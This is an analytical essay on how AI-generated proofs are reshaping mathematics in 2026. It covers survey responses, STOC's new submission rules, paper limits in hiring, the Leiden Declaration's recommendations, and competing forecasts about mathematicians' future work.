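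Brandenberger and colleagues also published a random selection of about half the written answers. Some show that fear of being overtaken was already changing how people worked. Dave Anderson warned in October that a list of open problems had become a target, and several students had reached the same conclusion on their own. One had become afraid to share ongoing work, something they used to enjoy doing. Another thought it was no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. In one lab, a visiting graduate student heard about a problem the group had decided to solve mostly without AI, then privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof.

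Unreadable proofs were also delaying research. One respondent needed to understand an AI-generated paper to avoid repeating its results, but couldn't work out what the main theorem said. None of the human authors could explain it clearly, and the respondent's project had stalled for several weeks. A student with two years of funding left can't put such a project aside for a year, as a tenured professor can.

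Some respondents saw benefits. One credited AI with faster work and stronger results, and another was relieved that it might end the pressure to publish constantly. But one person who was getting more done was also more pessimistic, and expected AI to overtake humans at the remaining tasks within a year or so. Another pointed out that senior mathematicians had proved their ability before AI could do research, and asked how a future committee would recognize a good applicant "if an AI can replicate my papers".

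Mathematicians had seemed more hopeful in the summer, before the Navier–Stokes announcement. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and many were optimistic. The difference isn't necessarily a change of mind, because people may also be more cheerful with a journalist than on an anonymous form.

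### STOC's limits on papers

Researchers in theoretical computer science publish much of their best work at conferences, whose committees can change the rules from one year to the next. STOC, one of the leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027, and its committee calls the new rules experiments. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that AI has made it much easier for people to write a paper that solves an important problem without themselves understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it.

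The most obvious problem was the number of submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the previous two years. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50% and 66%, and those to the machine learning conference ICLR had gone from 20,000 to 60,000. The committee thought it could reasonably expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more if it did nothing, so it limited each author to five papers.

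STOC's public list reached 1,665 papers. If three people read each paper and the 99 committee members did all the reading, each member would have about 50 papers, compared with 24 in a normal year. Outside reviewers will do some of this reading, but they come from the same community and have their own papers to write. The limit on submissions per person stops anyone from submitting 30 papers, which few people ever did, but it can't do much about hundreds of extra people submitting one or two each.

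The video requirement is more interesting because it makes a submission take more of the author's time. An AI can write a paper in an hour while its user does something else, but an author now has to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the result, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help prepare the talk but require an author to give it and be visible on screen. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The count of 1,665 dates from before the video deadline of 16 November, so a sharp drop afterwards would suggest that many authors couldn't explain their papers or didn't think the video was worth the effort.

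This comes close to Terence Tao's rule that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk on a result before they publish it. But a recording is a weaker test than a live talk, because nobody can interrupt with a question. An author could memorize an explanation that an AI wrote and be unable to say anything beyond it. Reviewers may not catch this, since they aren't required to watch the videos. The 1,665 videos would last about 550 to 830 hours in total, so one person watching full time would need at least three months.

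Reviewers may also reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee says it won't judge production quality, but a nervous speaker or someone presenting in a second language could still be at a disadvantage. The rule is meant to screen out people who don't understand their own papers, and it would be unfortunate if it mainly excluded people who are uncomfortable on camera.

Authors also have to sign their submissions and post them publicly. Signing makes people accountable for their work and makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Public posting discourages people from submitting half-finished drafts and lets reviewers use AI without leaking a confidential paper. But signing lets reviewers favor famous names, which anonymous review is mainly meant to prevent. Public posting also exposes a paper to the danger that the survey respondents described. Between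 the deadline on 2 November and the decisions on 1 February, anyone can give a submission to an AI and ask for a stronger theorem.

STOC lets authors use AI as long as they disclose any substantial use. This is more realistic than a ban, which nobody could enforce. But disclosure depends on honesty, and authors have less reason to be honest if they think reviewers will hold AI use against them.

### Three papers per applicant

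A group of theoretical computer science faculty has proposed something similar for hiring, in two guidelines that Fortnow (2026) passes on in *How Will We Judge?*. The first is that committees should consider at most three of an applicant's works from July 2026 onward, along with any number of earlier ones. The second is that they should test more thoroughly than before whether applicants understand those works, for example with a blackboard talk or longer technical interviews.

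The first guideline removes most of the reward for writing many papers. If an applicant already has three good ones, a fourth helps only if it is better than one of those. That should eventually help conferences too, since many people submit papers to improve their job applications. Fortnow likes the guidelines. He quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count" and asks why it took AI to make his field put quality before quantity.

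Under the July cutoff, older papers count as better evidence of what a person can do alone, which is reasonable but hard on the youngest applicants. Someone who finished several papers in 2024 can use them all, while a student who began research in the summer of 2026 can use only three works and has no way to show what they could have done without AI. The limit could also encourage people to use the most expensive model available on the most famous problem they can find, since only their three most impressive results will matter.

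The second guideline is supposed to prevent this, and a live interview is much harder to fake than a recorded talk. But a department with several hundred applicants can interview only a few, and it has to choose them from papers, statements and recommendation letters. Fortnow notes that AI now seems to write many of the letters. When he chaired a department, he asked each applicant to upload a single paper, and he isn't sure that someone read every one. He suggests that an AI could conduct first interviews to check how well applicants understand their work, but he suspects that computer science departments would be uneasy about this.

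European committees have already tried the first half of the proposal. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes a common system in which applicants attach three papers and committees ignore how many others they have written. The main German and Dutch funding agencies judge a researcher's record by a few attached publications, and the UK's national evaluation of universities works on the same principle. Huiberts thinks this system answers how to hire in the age of AI. It does show that committees can stop counting papers, although Huiberts still met members who counted until reminded of the policy. But European committees developed the system when applicants nearly always understood their own papers, so it doesn't show whether committees can tell who understands an AI-assisted proof.

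Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want to go further and base hiring on sustained mathematical conversation, including talks, discussion, mentoring and collaborative work. This would be a much better test, but it would also favor applicants the committee already knows, because long conversations are easiest with people in one's own circle.

Applicants also need to know which criteria a department will use. One survey respondent said uncertainty about this was the biggest source of stress. Harlev, then a PhD student at Cornell, wrote *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) in September. It asked committees to rewrite their job listings for the current season to state which activities they expect to stay valuable, and then to reward those activities. Applicants may be better off with even a mediocre rule they know in advance than with a good one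 that each committee invents after the deadline.

### What journals and societies ask for

Mathematicians publish mainly in journals, where refereeing often takes a year or more. Their shared principles come from the Leiden Declaration, produced at a workshop in the Netherlands and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Its 23 recommendations are for individual mathematicians, for mathematical organizations and nonprofit funders, and for policymakers. Tao discusses four of the recommendations for individuals.

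The first is to include a section in every paper disclosing the AI systems and other tools used. Many journals, publishers and professional organizations already have guidelines for this. The aim is to keep people from using AI secretly for fear of criticism, which Tao thinks mathematicians should prevent at all costs. But Fortnow expects authors to word their disclosures carefully once committees start judging people by them, and one survey respondent already doubted that colleagues were being truthful.

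Another recommendation is to make papers easier to review by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. This would save referees a lot of checking, but it wouldn't help them decide whether a result is interesting. The November proof also showed how little readers may learn about the ideas from a formal proof.

The declaration also reserves credit and responsibility for people, so that someone always has to answer for a paper. STOC likewise requires all listed authors to be human. This rule works well for assigning responsibility, but less well for assigning credit when, as with the Riemann hypothesis, the human author says the machine did much of the hardest part.

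The last of the four is to actively look for earlier work and credit it, because AI tools often leave it out. Experts can do this easily, but the people who most need to do it are those who used AI to solve a problem in an unfamiliar field, and they can't tell that a reference is missing unless they ask an expert or another AI.

These are recommendations, so each journal still has to decide whether to enforce them. Some respondents to the survey were tired of declarations and wanted decisions. One asked to hear from people who could speak officially for departments, universities, journals and funding agencies, because most opinions so far had come from individuals. Another suggested that journals refuse any paper whose author can't submit a video lecture explaining it. The journal *Mathematical Discourse* already peer-reviews videos of research talks. This will earn people credit for explaining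 only if hiring committees start counting a good talk as a publication.

### An industrial era

Forecasts about AI and mathematics were unreliable in 2026. In the slides for his November talk *The Future of Mathematics*, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University recalled that in January he was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that software was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and by November 2026 he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. It therefore seems wise to ask what would show any given forecast to be wrong.

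Tao forecasts an "industrial era" in which proofs, which used to be scarce, become plentiful. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October talk, he explains why this change came to mathematics before other professions. People agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check it. Proofs are entirely text and require no physical experiments. AI can also learn from a huge digital literature. Few other professions have all three advantages, and AI companies invested heavily in mathematics, so the shift to plentiful proofs has already begun. Journals, prizes, hiring criteria and even the idea of a research program were designed for a time when proofs were scarce, and Tao expects them to work badly until people redesign them.

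Tao is optimistic because of what happened early in the 20th century, when Bertrand Russell's paradox and Kurt Gödel's theorems threw the foundations of mathematics into crisis. Mathematicians had to state rules they had always taken for granted, and the rules they settled on made it possible for computers to check proofs a century later. He expects the present crisis to make them state their goals just as clearly. In the earlier crisis, however, mathematicians did not face a cheaper substitute for their work.

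Tao also expects that mathematicians will never run out of work, because there are infinitely many problems and no limit to how hard they can be. In October he noted that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even after enormous amounts of computing. On OpenAI's list, for example, the model made no progress on about nine in ten problems. But an infinite supply of hard problems doesn't guarantee that people will want to solve them.

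P versus NP, the most famous hard problem left, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow predicts that P and NP are different and that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine". He thinks there are no good approaches to the problem, and he compares using AI models on it to asking a crowd of cavemen to get to the moon. He posted this nine days after Anthropic released a proof of the algebraic version. If an AI settles P versus NP in the next few years, it will be much harder to argue that there will always be problems beyond AI's reach.

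The comparison with industry could also fail because industry usually needs many workers, each doing part of the job. The ninety people who translated Masullo's manuscript into Lean look like an early example of this division of labor in mathematics. But Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis more or less alone with Claude, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem without a large team of mathematicians. If most important results keep appearing this way, mathematical output may grow to an industrial scale without creating the jobs that industry usually does.

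### Explaining proofs and choosing questions

Many mathematicians expect their work to shift from proving theorems to explaining them and deciding what to ask next. Etingof and Gerovitch describe this as the end of an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians build careers on being first to prove something. They expect understanding, judgment and communication to matter more. They think mathematicians could not go back to working as before even if AI progress stopped today, because an AI can already produce a decent result in an hour with little or no help.

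In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue with Thomas Koberda of the University of Virginia, Alex Kontorovich claims that people will still earn money from mathematics even if AI surpasses them at essentially every technical task. One reason, given in Avigad's slides, is that people need mathematics to use AI safely, to make sure that its results serve their goals, and to keep control over their own decisions. For example, an engineer has to understand what a theorem about a control system means to tell whether it is the right theorem.

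This is a good argument for having some people who understand mathematics, but it doesn't show how many are needed. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if digesting proofs became the main creative task. In the written answers, one person couldn't imagine anyone funding such work on a large scale and suspected that people with tenure were leading the conversation. Another didn't expect the job to be very pleasant. A third objected to the word "digestion", claiming it came from AI companies. Others were more hopeful and thought departments would start to value good teaching.

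Explaining may not be safer from AI than proving. In *Why read proofs anymore?*, a dialogue based loosely on a real dinner conversation, Fortnow and his co-blogger Bill Gasarch go through the usual reasons for reading a proof. They say that someone who wants to adapt its methods to a new theorem can ask ChatGPT to do it, and that someone looking for student projects needs only the theorem's statement, though AI may soon suggest projects too. The reasons they have left are beauty and personal enlightenment, and they agree that people should still know how to prove simple things, "and maybe a few tougher things as well".

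Gasarch's new book with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi, a guide of more than 500 pages to which problems are hard for computers, shows how difficult it is to keep an explanation up to date. Three of its chapters are built on conjectures that AI systems refuted in October. Someone has to rewrite those chapters, which could be evidence that there will be plenty of explaining to do. But the next edition could also become outdated, which is a reason not to spend years on it.

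Job listings should be the best test of this forecast. If departments are still hiring mainly for new theorems in three years, and people who write excellent surveys can't get jobs, then mathematicians will have written about the shift but it won't have happened. The forecast would also be weaker if experts compared explanations without knowing who wrote them and regularly preferred the ones by AI. The part about choosing questions can be tested separately, by whether mathematicians begin to take up questions proposed by an AI as readily as those from their colleagues.

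### Mathematics as an experimental science

Elise Cutts's comparison of AI to a telescope suggests a third possibility. Mathematicians have always experimented by working out examples, but trying to prove a conjecture could take months, so they had to choose carefully which ones to attempt. If an attempt takes an hour with AI, they can test dozens of conjectures, change one assumption at a time, and look for patterns in which ones are true.

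Some people already work like this. One survey respondent asks an AI to carry out an idea and usually gets back a counterexample or a lemma that is almost harder than the original problem. The respondent then revises the idea and tries again, which sometimes leads to real progress. Etingof and Gerovitch propose organizing such work in research labs, where a group would think together and check the AI's output.

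Mathematicians could adopt the working habits of physicists and biologists without accepting the same uncertainty, because a mathematical experiment could end in a proof. A biologist who has seen the same result in 1,000 mice might still be wrong about the next one, but a mathematician who sees a pattern in 1,000 cases can ask for a proof of the general statement and have Lean check it.

Another respondent found that the AI's suggestions kept the work moving but also led them to miss some obvious observations the AI hadn't suggested. It is hard to keep looking for a sixth idea after getting five from an AI. If many mathematicians use the same few models, they may all miss the same things. Scientists also need to see failed experiments, but OpenAI has published little about the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve.

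A lack of discoveries that depend on trying many cases would count against this forecast. If in five years the most influential new conjectures still come from people who thought about one theory for a long time, and hardly any come from large batches of AI attempts, then AI will have been useful mainly for answering questions that mathematicians already had.

### Little work left

The bleakest forecast is that mathematicians will soon have little to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a talk called "The End of Mathematics" by Daniel Litt, a professor at the University of Toronto. In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, and the expertise disappears. He thought this unlikely but wanted mathematicians to act urgently to prevent it. In *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics*, Abbes and Miller (2026) compared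 the AI companies to a foreign power that occupies a country, takes its resources and threatens its people's livelihood.

This could happen even if AI never becomes as good as the best mathematicians, as long as the people who pay them believe it has. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between AI credits for a professor and a postdoc who costs 20 times as much, while the company selling the credits insists that the AI is just as good. Another feared that human understanding of mathematics would decline even if AI could answer any mathematical question, because fewer people would be paid to study the subject.

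Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) rejects a future in which academic mathematicians refuse to use AI and try to preserve the subject as a human art, because anyone who cares about applications can't ignore what AI discovers. It points out that chess is thriving although computers have long been much better than people. But chess players earn money because people enjoy watching them, and very few will pay to watch someone prove a lemma. Teaching is a better reason for hope, since universities employ mathematicians largely to teach students in other subjects.

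The job market is hard to interpret so far. Fortnow expected demand for computer science professors to collapse as student numbers fell, but he saw quite a few departments advertising several positions. Most of the hiring was at well-endowed universities and flagship state universities. He expected the strongest theory students to find good jobs and the next group to have more trouble than in the past. If the number of jobs and PhD places in mathematics holds up for several years while AI keeps solving problems, the bleak forecast will look wrong. A fall would be harder to interpret, because American universities have many other financial problems. Comparing mathematics with subjects in which AI has solved no famous problems would help. If history departments shrink just as fast, theorem-proving AI is probably not the main cause.

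Some people predict a shortage of mathematicians. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) concludes that there won't be enough people for all the work, in mathematics or in any other industry. One survey respondent found it equally plausible that AI would reduce demand for mathematicians or that it would increase demand, because more of them would be needed to keep up with the machines. Vacancies that departments can't fill and rising pay for new PhDs would be evidence of a shortage.

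In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) recalls undergraduate classmates who could understand new ideas, but more slowly than the best in the class. Almost all of them gave up on becoming research mathematicians. He now expects every mathematician to experience being unable to keep up. If they respond as those students did, departures alone could cause a shortage of mathematicians.
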